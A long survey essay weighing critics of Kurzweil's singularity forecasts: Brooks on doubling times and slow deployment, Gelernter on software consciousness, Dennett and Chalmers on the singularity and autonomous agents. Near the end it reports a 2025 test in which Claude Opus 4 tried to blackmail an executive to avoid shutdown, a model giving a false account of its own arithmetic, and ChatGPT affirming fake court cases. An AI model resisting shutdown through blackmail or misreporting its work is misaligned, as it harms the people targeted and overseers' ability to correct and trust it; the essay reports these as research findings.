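For any quantity with a doubling time T,

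time needed = T × log₂(target / present value)

"Exponential" describes only how T behaves. The wait also depends on how many doublings remain, and quantum factoring needs 989. Kurzweil's hardware forecast needed 22 to get from what $1,000 bought in 2000 to his estimate for a human brain, which is why it could be roughly right within a few decades. Nobody can specify the target for his software forecast.

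The growth has also had no practical value so far. An ordinary laptop factors a 35-bit number in a fraction of a second, since it needs to try fewer than 200,000 possible divisors. Brooks mentions that a large conventional computer simulating a quantum one had factored a 39-bit number.

The 730 years should not be taken as a forecast, though. Today's quantum computers fail because errors accumulate, and Shor's method assumes that there are none. If engineers learn to correct errors on a large scale, the machines may jump from factoring tiny numbers to factoring very large ones without passing slowly through the sizes in between. In 2019 two researchers estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 20 million quantum bits, the basic units of such a machine. By 2025 one of them had cut the estimate to under a million. Brooks doubts that new methods of error correction will reach large-scale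 production within ten years, but he bases that on his judgement of the engineering, not on the curve.

### Performance, competence and magic

If a stranger says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, people can assume that the stranger also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a baby can play. In 2017 Brooks pointed out that a program could produce the same caption and have "no chance" of answering those questions. People still judge the program as they would the stranger, so they expect far too much of it.

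Language models that accept images now answer all of Brooks's Frisbee questions easily, but he kept the principle and applied it to them. At the start of 2023 he wrote "Calm down people", and a few months later, in *What Will Transformers Transform?*, he stood by that advice while expecting the models to yield valuable tools. In a passage quoted in *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype*, he argues that because fluent people usually know what they are talking about, listeners assume a fluent machine has the knowledge and reasoning to do any office job. According to Futurism, he told IEEE Spectrum that GPT-4 had no underlying model of the world.

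While adapting a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, for Apple's M1 chip, Brooks asked ChatGPT which system functions to use. It gave him detailed instructions for using plausibly named functions that did not exist. A human programmer who wrote so confidently about Apple's software would probably not have invented them. Brooks says that specialised coding assistants no longer have this problem, and he calls the improvement real progress, though in a narrow field.

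Brooks's principle that success at one task is little evidence of a machine's other abilities should also restrain sceptics, because the same is true of failure. Some language models in 2024 miscounted the r's in "strawberry" but could solve quite advanced mathematics problems, whereas a person who could not count the letters in a word would be hopeless at mathematics. The principle is a reason to test each ability separately, not to have low expectations in general.

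Kurzweil uses the Turing test as the mark of human-level AI. In the test, a judge must infer general intelligence from conversation, an inference Brooks distrusts. Kurzweil thinks a long enough conversation would expose any serious gap. That is plausible for gaps in knowledge and reasoning, but much less so for gaps in the ability to do a job over several months.

To explain his objection to treating future technology as magic, Brooks imagines Isaac Newton being brought to the present and handed an iPhone that plays music, lights up a dark chapel and displays Newton's own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton could not guess how the phone worked, so he could not guess its limits either. He might not realise that it needs recharging, and he might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks says he faces the same problem when people tell him he cannot imagine how powerful a future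 AI will be. Nobody could refute such a claim, so he considers it a matter of faith. In Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the interviewer, Russ Roberts, compared it to a medieval view of God.

This is a fair complaint about some forecasts of superintelligence, but less so about Kurzweil's, because he gives dates and numbers that other people can check. It also applies to claims about what a technology can't do, since Newton would have been just as wrong to insist that the device could not show him a moving picture. Brooks is right that everything has limits, but those limits may be far beyond human ability.

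### From demonstration to everyday use

The last of the seven mistakes, and the one Brooks knows best from experience, is overestimating how quickly new technology is deployed. A website can release new features almost hourly because another copy of a program costs almost nothing, and Silicon Valley has got used to that pace. Physical equipment costs money to replace, so its owners keep using it. The US Air Force still flies the B-52H bomber, last built in 1962. Brooks has seen factory computers running Windows 3.0, which Microsoft released in 1990. Most factories control their machines with a type of computer that dates from 1968, and technicians still program it as though it were a network of electrical relays. Changing anything takes consultants weeks. On the day Brooks wrote, Tesla was advertising for technicians to do this kind of work in its car factory.

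A calculation for cars shows roughly how long the delay could be. Americans own about 290 million cars and light trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year. If every new vehicle sold from tomorrow were self-driving, replacing the old ones would take about 18 years. Driverless taxis could shorten this, since one taxi can serve many households, but people would first have to give up the cars they own.

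In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, a post from August 2026, Brooks extends the argument to the whole life of an invention. He argues that forecasters go wrong because they jump from one speed to another.

| Stage | How long Brooks thinks it takes | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research, up to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks |
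| Hype | Can take off within about a year | Advertisements for "AI agents" on San Francisco buses |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, driverless cars |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of deployment at scale | Electricity in homes, container shipping |

Neural networks began with a mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, and the type engineers still use took shape by 1960. Networks with many layers overtook other methods of labelling images in 2012, and language models followed about a decade later. Brooks counts this as sixty years of research. Once a laboratory technology works, he says, a gold rush often follows, with a major improvement every six months or so. People who first notice the field at that point mistake this pace for the normal one.

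Brooks's account of software starts with Unix, the operating system Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Linux, a free version, appeared in 1991. Every computer science student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Linux now runs most of the computers behind websites and billions of mobile devices. His hardware example starts in 1987, when he attended a talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. By 2026 Waymo, the leading American driverless taxi service, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still very few compared with the city's ordinary cars.

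These durations depend a good deal on which start and end points Brooks chooses. By the mid-2000s Linux already ran most of the world's fastest supercomputers, so Microsoft's adoption is a late end point. Language models are sixty years old if he counts from the artificial neurons of 1960, but ChatGPT was released only five years after the transformer, the network design behind these models. Critics found that Kurzweil had the same freedom in choosing milestones for his lists.

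Brooks's own career supplies a better documented case. In 1985 he and two researchers in Toulouse independently worked out how a robot could correct its map. A robot's estimate of its position drifts as it moves, but when it recognises a place it has visited before, it can fix the whole route. Brooks writes in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that hundreds of people then worked on the idea, and that it took thirty years to start becoming practical. He gives much of the credit for its present success to cheap graphics chips, which favours Kurzweil. Exponentially cheaper computing did eventually make the idea work, but a chart of chip prices would not have shown when.

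### Whether AI will spread faster

ChatGPT spread much faster than the twenty years or more that Brooks says software typically takes. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and by September 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide. This was possible partly because its users already had phones and internet connections, which had themselves taken decades to spread. Brooks allows for this when he writes that software can reach thousands of machines quickly "if the machines already exist", but he applies the twenty-year figure even then, and it is clearly no longer a safe rule for consumers.

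Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. In 2026 only about 22% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. If adoption follows a logistic curve through those two figures, with a ceiling of 100%, half of firms will use AI by about 2030 and nine-tenths by about 2035, thirteen years after ChatGPT appeared. Two measurements are a poor basis for a forecast, and a firm can count as a user without having changed much. Thirteen years would still be fast by Brooks's standard, though slow compared with ChatGPT's own growth.

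Brooks admits in his scorecard that he also did not foresee the growth of one hardware technology, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. Its total number of launches rose from 46 at the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later. He calculates that the total grew by 38% a year, which means it doubled about every two years and two months.

Brooks is much more scornful of companies that make humanoid robots. One chief executive has said they will be in 10% of American households by 2030, and Brooks replies that no technology has ever come close to scaling that fast. He overstates this, since about 12 million Americans used an iPhone by the spring of 2010, less than three years after it went on sale, or one for every ten households. But the iPhone was a finished product that replaced something people already carried. The robots Brooks describes still need a remote human operator to work in a home, cannot get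 up after a fall, and run for minutes on a battery. Even if American homes had held 10,000 of them at the start of 2026, the number would have to double about every six months to reach 13 million by the end of 2030.

A reader of the "Four Time Scales" post suggested that the cycles are getting shorter, so generative AI might need ten years where older inventions needed twenty to fifty. Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake about every technology he had discussed, and that the reader wanted to belong to a chosen generation.

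That answer addresses the reader's motives but not the evidence, some of which supports the reader. Kurzweil has long pointed out that the telephone took about 35 years to reach a quarter of Americans, television 26, the mobile phone 13 and the Web 7. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and reported in 2010 that newer ones had spread faster than older ones over two centuries, though the average delay between invention and adoption was still 45 years. Brooks is right that people regularly exaggerate how special their own time is, but he has not shown that the speed of deployment stays constant.

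A product takes longer to reshape an economy than to be adopted because people have to reorganise their work around it. When American factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been, kept the old shafts and belts, and gained little. Most of the large gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had given each machine its own motor and laid out their buildings to suit the flow of work.

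Software agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, might shorten this stage as electric motors could not. Much of the delay Brooks describes comes from experts figuring out how an old system works and rewriting it, and coding assistants already do some of that. An agent that could read forty-year-old factory code would save weeks of consultants' work. Rewiring the machines, training the staff and settling who pays for mistakes would still take time. If software work accounts for half of a twenty-year deployment, the deployment would still take ten years even if agents did that work instantly.

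Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a list of changes that Brooks says are not imminent, including the end of coding as a job, humanoid robots in physical work, and the worldwide replacement of drivers. Every item is about deployment, so Brooks could be right about all of them even if a machine reaches human level in a laboratory in 2029, as Kurzweil predicts. The two men disagree more directly about 2045, when Kurzweil expects human life to have changed beyond recognition. That is only 23 years after the release of ChatGPT, and fifty years of deployment from that release would last until 2072.

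## David Gelernter on machine consciousness

Rodney Brooks opened the MIT debate of 30 November 2006 by saying that researchers were fairly sure they could build intelligent programs. He asked the speakers whether such programs would be conscious or just "superintelligent zombies", which behave like people but experience nothing. Kurzweil argued that machines could be conscious. His opponent was David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist known for his work on parallel computing.

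Kurzweil distinguished subjective experience from apparent consciousness, which is a convincing display of emotion. Gelernter cared only about private mental states, such as recalling a memory and enjoying it without anyone else noticing. He argued that software would almost certainly never have such states, and that researchers would not build even an unconscious intelligence unless they changed their approach.

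### The range of human thought

Gelernter criticized AI researchers for studying only a narrow part of thinking. People reason step by step when they are wide awake. As they tire, they rely more on habit and memory, then drift from one association to the next, and finally dream. He called this range the cognitive continuum. He saw no reason why software could not reproduce it, "but only if we try".

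Gelernter gave a fuller account in *Artificial Intelligence Is Lost in the Woods* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), which grew partly out of the debate. In his view, a single quantity, mental focus, rises and falls during the day and largely determines how a person thinks. Analysis needs high focus because the thinker has to keep the premises and the goal in mind at once. Common sense needs less because it depends on remembering a similar case. When focus is lowest, people no longer control their thoughts and experience them as dreams.

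Emotion grows stronger as focus falls, and Gelernter uses this to explain creativity. He treats emotion as a function that assigns to each memory m the feeling E(m) that it produces in a particular person. If two very different memories, a and b, produce nearly the same feeling, so that

E(a) ≈ E(b)

then one can bring the other to mind, and the person has found an analogy. By this account, Shakespeare could compare someone to a summer's day because both made him feel the same way. Gelernter calls the continuum a "prescientific theory", and he gives no way to measure either focus or E.

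Gelernter had once tried to build such a system. According to *Encounters with the Archgenius*, a 2016 profile in Time, he and a colleague worked on a program with a kind of dial that would move it between strict logic and loose association. It didn't do quite what he had hoped, though they later used it to improve software for medical diagnosis. In the same profile, he said AI would be impossible "until a computer can hallucinate".

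Language models are a fair test of Gelernter's claim about method. Engineers built them without a theory of focus or emotion, yet the models learned to reason, use common sense and, unevenly, draw analogies. In 2023 Taylor Webb and two colleagues at UCLA reported that GPT-3 matched or beat students on most of their analogy problems. In 2024 Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that GPT models did much worse than people when the problems used a reordered alphabet.

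The models even have a dial, called temperature, that controls how predictably they choose words. If one word is 100 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, the odds at temperature T are

100^(1/T) to 1

At a temperature of 0.5 the odds are 10,000 to 1, and at 2 they are only 10 to 1, so the text wanders more. The resemblance to Gelernter's dial is superficial, because temperature only changes how random the final choice of word is, whereas in his theory a drowsy person's associations follow feelings. Nor is a model dreaming when engineers say it hallucinates; they mean that it states something false with confidence.

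Gelernter could answer, as a defender of Allen and Greaves might, that the models acquired the whole range from human writing. But he had said researchers would have to reproduce it deliberately, and they did not. He came closer in 2016, when he told Time that deep learning could imitate unfocused thought if someone compiled a huge database of people's images, sensations and emotions. His theory was wrong about how engineers would have to build broad, useful intelligence, though it may still describe something a complete imitation of a human mind would need.

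### Running a program by hand

Gelernter's argument about consciousness depends on what software is. A program is a list of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or checking which is larger. Any computer with enough memory can carry them out, and so can a person with paper and enough time.

1. If running the right program creates consciousness, it does so whoever or whatever runs it.
2. A person could run that program by hand.
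3. This would not bring a second conscious being into existence.
4. So running a program does not create consciousness, on a computer or anywhere else.

Gelernter could not see where the new consciousness would be, unless it was "floating in the air someplace". In 2007 he suggested that anyone who wants to know what it is like to be a computer running an advanced AI program should spend an afternoon sorting a deck of cards, shuffling it, and sorting it again. He thinks the argument does not apply to brains, because nobody can extract a set of instructions from a brain and carry them out elsewhere.

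Kurzweil called Gelernter's argument a sophisticated version of John Searle's Chinese room. In 1980 Searle imagined sitting in a room and following rules for answering written questions in Chinese. His answers would convince a Chinese speaker, though he would understand none of them, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese, even if the person does not. Gelernter addresses this reply more directly by denying that any new mind appears in the system, but he still has to justify the denial.

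At the debate, Kurzweil answered that rules that could handle any question in Chinese would be immensely complex, and that consciousness emerges from complexity whatever the system is made of. He also stressed that the brain's connections all work at once. Gelernter pointed out that a single processor can do everything a trillion processors do together, only more slowly. If consciousness requires many things to happen at once, it depends on more than the program, which conflicts with Kurzweil's view that the material doesn't matter.

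Kurzweil made a stronger case when he applied the argument to the brain. Each neuron is a small machine that shuffles chemicals and understands nothing, so he asked why neurons can produce a mind if shuffling symbols cannot. Gelernter replied that the chemistry itself may matter. His 2007 analogy was that enough water molecules make water but no number of krypton atoms does, and that people can know this without knowing how water works.

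Gelernter's example at the debate was ultramarine, a blue pigment that painters could once get only from the stone lapis lazuli. Nobody could know that a substitute was possible until chemists found one. (He dated this to the late nineteenth century, but it happened in the 1820s.) The artificial pigment has essentially the same chemical structure as the natural one, which fits his argument. But painters could check the substitute by looking at it, and we have no similar way to check for consciousness.

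The argument fails as a proof because step 3 assumes the conclusion. Gelernter supported that step by noting that people have executed small algorithms by hand and nothing strange happened. He admitted that he did not know what would happen with a program billions of pages long, and added, "I may be wrong." An afternoon of sorting cards is a very small sample of the computation a large program does. GPT-3, for example, does about 350 billion arithmetic operations to choose one word or word fragment. A person doing one operation a second without rest would need about 11,000 years for that, and more than a million years for a short paragraph.

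A longer trial would not help much, though. If the calculation did create a second mind, the person doing the arithmetic would have no reason to notice it, just as a neuron does not notice the thoughts it helps to produce. Gelernter and Kurzweil would both expect the person to feel only boredom, so anyone who accepts step 3 must already believe that programs do not create minds.

The argument still has some force against Kurzweil. He is committed to the view that the right program is conscious on any hardware, which implies that someone working through it with a pencil could, over millions of years, create a being that suffers. He can accept this, since it is not obvious that a kilogram and a half of cells should be able to suffer either, but many people will see it as a good reason to doubt that consciousness depends on the program alone. Gelernter's argument leaves open whether some other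 kind of machine could be conscious. At MIT he said "maybe" to the general question of whether a conscious machine is possible, and objected only to making one out of software.

### Gelernter's later statements

Gelernter became more certain over time. In 2006 he said that Kurzweil's view might be true, and in 2007 he called a conscious software mind "hugely unlikely, though not impossible". By 2012, in Big Questions Online's *Will Machines Ever Become Human?*, he was sure that digital computers would never be conscious, though he also wrote that they would "almost certainly be intelligent" some day. When a reader suggested that people might be simulations, Gelernter answered that he had already disproved this with a thought experiment, the same one he had earlier said he might be wrong about.

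Another reader pointed out that early computer scientists might have said the same about intelligence, since every known example came from an organic brain. This is a strong objection because Gelernter accepts that simple instructions can produce intelligence. A person running a chess program by hand could beat a champion without knowing why the moves were good. Intelligence differs from consciousness, however, in that anyone can check the quality of a chess move.

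In his Commentary essay *The Closing of the Scientific Mind*, Gelernter (2014) attacked scientists for belittling the human point of view. The passage in Hot Air's *The closing of the scientific mind* (2014) describes a "Kurzweil Cult" which teaches that after 2045 people will understand machines no better than "potato chips understand mathematical topology". This objection is mainly moral, and it does not show that Kurzweil's forecast is wrong. In a reply to the essay, the novelist David Brin counted Gelernter among those spreading hostility to science. Brin (2017) also called Gelernter's model of consciousness interesting but simplistic.

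In *The Grand Analogy*, Gelernter (2014) argued against treating the mind as the brain's software. Software moves easily between computers, he argued, but each mind stays with one brain. He added that minds depend on bodies. An embarrassed person, for example, blushes, feels the blush, and becomes more embarrassed. Kurzweil had already answered the first point at the debate, where he said that biology had merely left out "quick downloading ports". He was right that this difference proves little about experience, because patients would not become unconscious if surgeons learned to copy their brains.

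Gelernter (2015) declared in *Why Can't "Being" Be Computed?* that "computers will never think". This seems to contradict what he wrote in 2012, mostly because he now defined thought to include feeling. In *The Mind in Its Place*, an essay in Inference also from 2015, he still expected engineers to build imitation minds, "probably pretty good ones".

Gelernter's new argument was that no computer can produce french fries, because being fried is a physical state and computers produce only information. He thinks a person's happiness is also a physical state. He had made a similar point at MIT, saying that nobody gets wet in a simulated rainstorm. Kurzweil replied that a simulation of creativity produces real ideas. They disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness, which a simulated storm lacks, or addition, which a simulated calculator really performs, and each chose an example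 that suited his view.

In the Inference essay, Gelernter also calls consciousness "non-computable", a term he introduces with a theorem by Alan Turing. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. His theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, and an experience is not an answer to a question, so the theorem doesn't support Gelernter's claim.

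### Capable machines and uploaded people

Even if Gelernter is right about consciousness, Kurzweil does not have to change any forecast of what machines will be able to do. The two men expected much the same behaviour from machines. In his 2012 essay, Gelernter imagined a computer that insists it is conscious, calls anyone who doubts this a hypocrite, and walks away sulking. Kurzweil had predicted at MIT that people would come to believe such machines, partly because "they'll get mad at us if we don't believe them". His forecast for 2029 depends on the Turing test, which a machine could pass without being conscious.

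A forecast that machines will be conscious by a certain date is much harder to score. Kurzweil said that nobody could build a consciousness detector without making philosophical assumptions. Gelernter judges by similarity to himself, so he attributes a mind even to a person who is unconscious. Brooks asked each man what would change his mind, and neither could say. According to MIT News, Brooks said afterwards that he disagreed with both.

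One member of the audience suggested asking the machine whether it was conscious. Kurzweil answered that characters in video games already claimed to be angry or sad, and nobody believed them. A language model's answer is not much better evidence, because the model learned from people's descriptions of their own inner lives, and its makers can train it to answer yes or no.

Kurzweil's prediction that people will accept machines as conscious is easier to check. In a survey of 300 Americans published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that about two-thirds thought it at least possible that ChatGPT has experiences. This is well short of general acceptance, but it suggests Kurzweil may be right about what people will believe, whether or not the belief is true.

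Gelernter's objection matters most for Kurzweil's hope of uploading people's minds. If software cannot be conscious, an upload might talk like the person and reassure the family but would experience nothing. In 2012 Gelernter raised a further objection that applies even if software can be conscious. He asked whether someone killed by a meteorite two minutes after being uploaded would be any less dead because the simulation existed. Even a conscious copy could be someone else, since it and the original would both have been alive during those two minutes. Kurzweil therefore needs to show both that software can be conscious and that a copy continues the original person's life.

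Kurzweil could avoid making a copy by replacing the brain gradually. When an audience member asked whether someone with an artificial part in their brain would still be conscious, he said "absolutely" and cited implants for Parkinson's disease. He overstated what those implants do. They send electrical pulses that change the activity of a faulty circuit but do not take over the work of its neurons. Gelernter responded with a warning about lobotomies and did not answer the question.

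The gradual replacement of neurons is a difficult case for Gelernter. If surgeons replaced a patient's neurons one by one with computerised parts that sent the same signals, the patient would go on talking and behaving normally. Gelernter would have to say that the patient's experience faded or stopped at some point without the patient ever mentioning it. He might answer that no such part could do everything a neuron does, but that is a claim about biology that researchers could eventually test.

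Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 also involves merging living brains with machines. If Gelernter is right, the merged system could still solve problems that no human can, but its software would have no experiences, and the people would be conscious only through what remained of their brains.

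## Daniel Dennett on the singularity as an urban legend

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, spent his career defending the view of minds that Gelernter rejected. According to the Guardian's obituary, quoted in Against Professional Philosophy's *The Death of Dennett and The End of Materialism* (2024), he helped turn English-speaking philosophy from the study of language towards an alliance with science. He thought people are conscious machines, built from smaller machines that understand nothing. "We're robots made of robots made of robots," he told an audience in Brooklyn, in a debate transcribed in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019). He had also worked with Rodney Brooks on Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT.

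Dennett thought nobody was going to build human-level AI, and that planning for the singularity was a waste of effort. He agreed with Kurzweil that such machines are possible, and even accepted that some people's best friends might one day be robots.

### Possible but too expensive

In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, an essay from the 1990s, Dennett wrote that a conscious machine would probably always cost too much to build, although, unlike a perpetual motion machine, it would break no law of nature. He noted that nobody will ever assemble a gall bladder from individual atoms either, even though it consists only of atoms. In Brooklyn, he compared advanced AI to a bridge across the Atlantic, which engineers could build but never will. He added that the world already has plenty of conscious agents and that artificial ones would be worse.

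Dennett took the same position in his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), where he predicted that deep learning would not produce superhuman intelligence within fifty years. Two years later, he estimated that IBM's Watson was less than 1% of a conscious, intelligent agent and thought the rest would take many person-centuries of work.

Anyone who argues that a project costs too much has to say how its cost will change. A project that costs a million times what it is worth becomes worthwhile after its cost has halved 20 times, which takes 40 years if each halving takes two. The Atlantic bridge will stay foolish because steel and labour do not halve in price every two years. The price of computing has come much closer to doing so, and Kurzweil's whole case depends on that. Person-centuries are also less daunting than they sound, since a company with 2,000 engineers does 20 person-centuries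 of work a year.

There may also be a cheaper method. In 2017 a team at Cambridge grew human bile-duct cells on a scaffold and used them to repair gall bladders in mice. The cells grew into tissue, so the team did not have to place any atoms. Similarly, AI engineers trained language models instead of writing out the models' knowledge by hand. Dennett's argument is still reasonable for a machine with a human's full emotional life, which few customers need. It is much weaker for a machine that can do most human work, because employers would pay a great deal for one whether or not it was conscious.

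### The 2015 essay

Dennett's best-known statement on the singularity is *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), a short answer to the website Edge's question that year about machines that think. He defined the singularity as the moment when AI surpasses its creators and takes over the world. Kurzweil forecasts a merger between people and machines, so the essay applies more directly to those who fear a takeover than to him.

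Dennett suggested that the idea of the singularity spreads for the same reason as the playground story that anyone who sneezes, belches and farts at the same time will die. Both are just plausible enough to be believed, and both have a thrilling conclusion. Famous believers such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking then make the singularity hard to dismiss as a joke.

Dennett's serious complaint was that alarms about the singularity distract people from a danger that doesn't depend on further breakthroughs. People are handing control of their lives to systems that can't think, and each step makes sense when they take it. A calculator is faster than pencil and paper, and GPS keeps track of people's location better than they can. If a program like Watson proved better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors would be morally obliged to use it, and one who overruled it would risk a malpractice suit. Dennett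 saw no area of human work that was clearly exempt.

Dennett had no objection to this as long as people kept their own skills from wasting away and did not deceive themselves about what the systems understand.

He thought the first condition very hard to meet. His example was Eliza, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966 (Dennett dates it to the early 1970s). It imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions, yet people confided in it. Similarly, when one of Dennett's teaching assistants shook Cog's hand, she screamed "It's alive!" because the arm, though clamped to a bench, moved so smoothly.

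Later events support his view, including some that involved experts. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a version of Watson meant to advise on cancer treatment, then shelved it without using it on patients. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that relied on fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were.

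There is now some evidence on the second condition too. In 2025 researchers in Poland reported on 19 doctors who had each performed thousands of colonoscopies and had begun using AI to help spot precancerous growths. In colonoscopies without the AI, the share in which they found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. But a fall of a fifth within months, even among such experienced doctors, is what Dennett feared.

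His two conditions give no way to tell which skills are worth keeping. In Brooklyn he asked whether anyone in the room could still work out a square root by hand, as he had learned to do at school. Losing that skill matters little, because calculators are cheap and seldom fail together. A skill matters more when people would need it urgently if the machine failed. Airlines therefore make pilots practise for failures in simulators, which costs money but lets them keep using the autopilot.

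### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers, one of the converts Dennett named, is a philosopher at New York University best known for the "hard problem" of why physical processes in the brain come with any experience. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he turned I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into an argument with explicit premises. He restated it in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012).

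1. There will be human-level AI within centuries.
2. Once there is, AI that surpasses human beings will follow within decades.
3. Once there is AI of that kind, a further AI will follow within decades that is as far beyond the smartest people as they are beyond mice.

Each premise holds unless something prevents it, such as a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next system. Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that engineers could copy a brain or reproduce what evolution did. He supports the second by arguing that the method that produces human-level AI could probably be extended a little.

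The third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in a designer's intelligence produces an equal gain in the intelligence of what it can design. If every generation gains at least δ, then n generations gain at least nδ, and there is no ceiling. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink. If each were half the one before, the total would be

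δ + δ/2 + δ/4 + … = 2δ

and progress would stop there. Chalmers answered that he had defined the steps so that each was at least δ. That repairs the logic, but it leaves open whether any real series of machines would satisfy the definition, and Thorstad's case for diminishing returns is a reason to doubt it. Chalmers said himself that his argument might turn on this thesis. He was disappointed that none of the 26 published commentaries concentrated on it.

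His timetable gives Kurzweil little support. He allows centuries for the first step, and in Brooklyn he said superintelligence would not arrive within fifty years.

Dennett's commentary, *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), was one of the 26. He praised Chalmers's article as a kind of mystery story whose solution comes only at the end. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012), he then set the singularity aside and wrote about consciousness. He asked why Chalmers, who accepts that a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious, still thinks physical facts leave consciousness unexplained. Chalmers replied that the two views are compatible, because even if neurons and chips are equally good at producing experience, the explanation may be equally incomplete for both.

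Chalmers found only one concrete objection to his main argument in Dennett's commentary, that any measure of intelligence people devise will be biased towards human abilities. He answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. This seems right, because a machine that far exceeded every scientist and general would matter enormously even if the test favoured human abilities.

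### Whether the singularity is a distraction

In the same commentary, Dennett called thinking about the singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime". In the passage that *Dualism (5)* (Goebel, 2024) quotes, he said people should worry about their dependence on the internet instead. He asked how banks would make payments, hospitals update their records and oil companies get fuel to local distributors if the internet crashed.

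A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed in July 2024 that the danger is real. It disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights while hospitals postponed operations. Most organisations recovered within days, which is some evidence against Dennett's 2015 prediction that an internet crash could destroy society in that time, though the internet itself kept working. Goebel, who agrees with Dennett about the singularity, compares the internet to the electricity grid, which people also cannot do without and are much better off having.

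Chalmers answered that a subject can be important even if others are more important. He wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. That would leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment. A hundred people is so few that Dennett would have needed to show either that the chance was far below 1% or that their thinking was useless, and he did neither.

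Dennett might have replied that a few vivid stories can use up the public's attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading headlines about AI catastrophes made people more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophes. The experiments measured opinions just after people had read the headlines, so they cannot show how legislators divide their time or how charities divide their money. Still, they are the most direct evidence on the question, and they count against Dennett's argument.

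His comparison with an urban legend does not settle whether the singularity will happen either. By Bayes' rule, news that an idea has become popular changes the odds that it is true as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance it spreads if true / chance it spreads if false)

If a thrilling story spreads equally well whether it is true or false, its popularity doesn't change the odds that it is true. Dennett therefore gives a good reason to ignore the singularity's popularity and celebrity supporters, but no reason to think the idea false. The theory that an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs was also plausible and thrilling when scientists proposed it in 1980, and most geologists now accept it.

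### Tools, agents and thinking

In Brooklyn, Dennett and Chalmers agreed about most of what is possible but disagreed about what companies and armies would do. Dennett wanted "smart tools" rather than artificial colleagues, because a colleague can take moral responsibility for a decision and he doubted that a machine could. One reason for his doubt was that a machine's owners could back it up and restore it, so it would not be vulnerable in the way people are.

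Chalmers called Dennett's vision beautiful but doubted that it was realistic. He gave the example of Tesla's navigation software, which only suggested routes until the company added a button that let the car follow them. He expected the same in finance and war, where waiting for a human to approve every step would be too slow. Dennett replied that if Chalmers was right, "we're in for a very bad future indeed".

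So far Chalmers looks right about the incentives. AI companies now sell agents that write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again, often without anyone approving each step. Engineers now usually train such systems instead of designing their behaviour, and Dennett had also warned that if they did this, people would not control how much autonomy the systems ended up with.

The 2015 essay's claim that artificial agents "can't think" was reasonable for a GPS system, but it is hard to apply to a program that works through an unfamiliar mathematical problem, notices a mistake and corrects it. The claim also fits poorly with Dennett's own philosophy. He had long argued that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it that way is the best way to predict what it will do, and he thought understanding came in degrees. By those standards, a coding agent has goals and understands some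 things about software.

Dennett's stricter test for human consciousness was whether a system can examine its own internal states, then examine that examination, and so on indefinitely. Current models do poorly on the first step. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. People also give false accounts of their own thinking, so this does not prove that the model lacks understanding, but its owners should not rely on its explanations.

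Dennett's warning holds even if machines are not clueless, as long as people give them authority beyond their competence. People were unlikely to do this with a narrow tool such as a GPS system, which nobody asked for legal advice, but it has become easier as machines' abilities have grown wider and more uneven.

But Dennett was wrong to treat this as an alternative to the danger from capable machines. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell submitted a question to the debate, Dennett agreed that a very intelligent system could pursue goals without being conscious. Such a system could do harm by pursuing the wrong goal well. In another experiment from 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model tried to blackmail him in 96% of the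 runs. The researchers had designed the situation to leave it few other options, but a lack of understanding did not make its plan fail.

### Counterfeit people

Dennett turned to language models in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (The Atlantic, May 2023). Governments punish forgery severely because fake money destroys trust in real money. He argued that programs posing as human beings would likewise destroy trust between people, and that democracy could not survive without that trust. He wanted the law to punish both those who make counterfeit people and those who pass them on.

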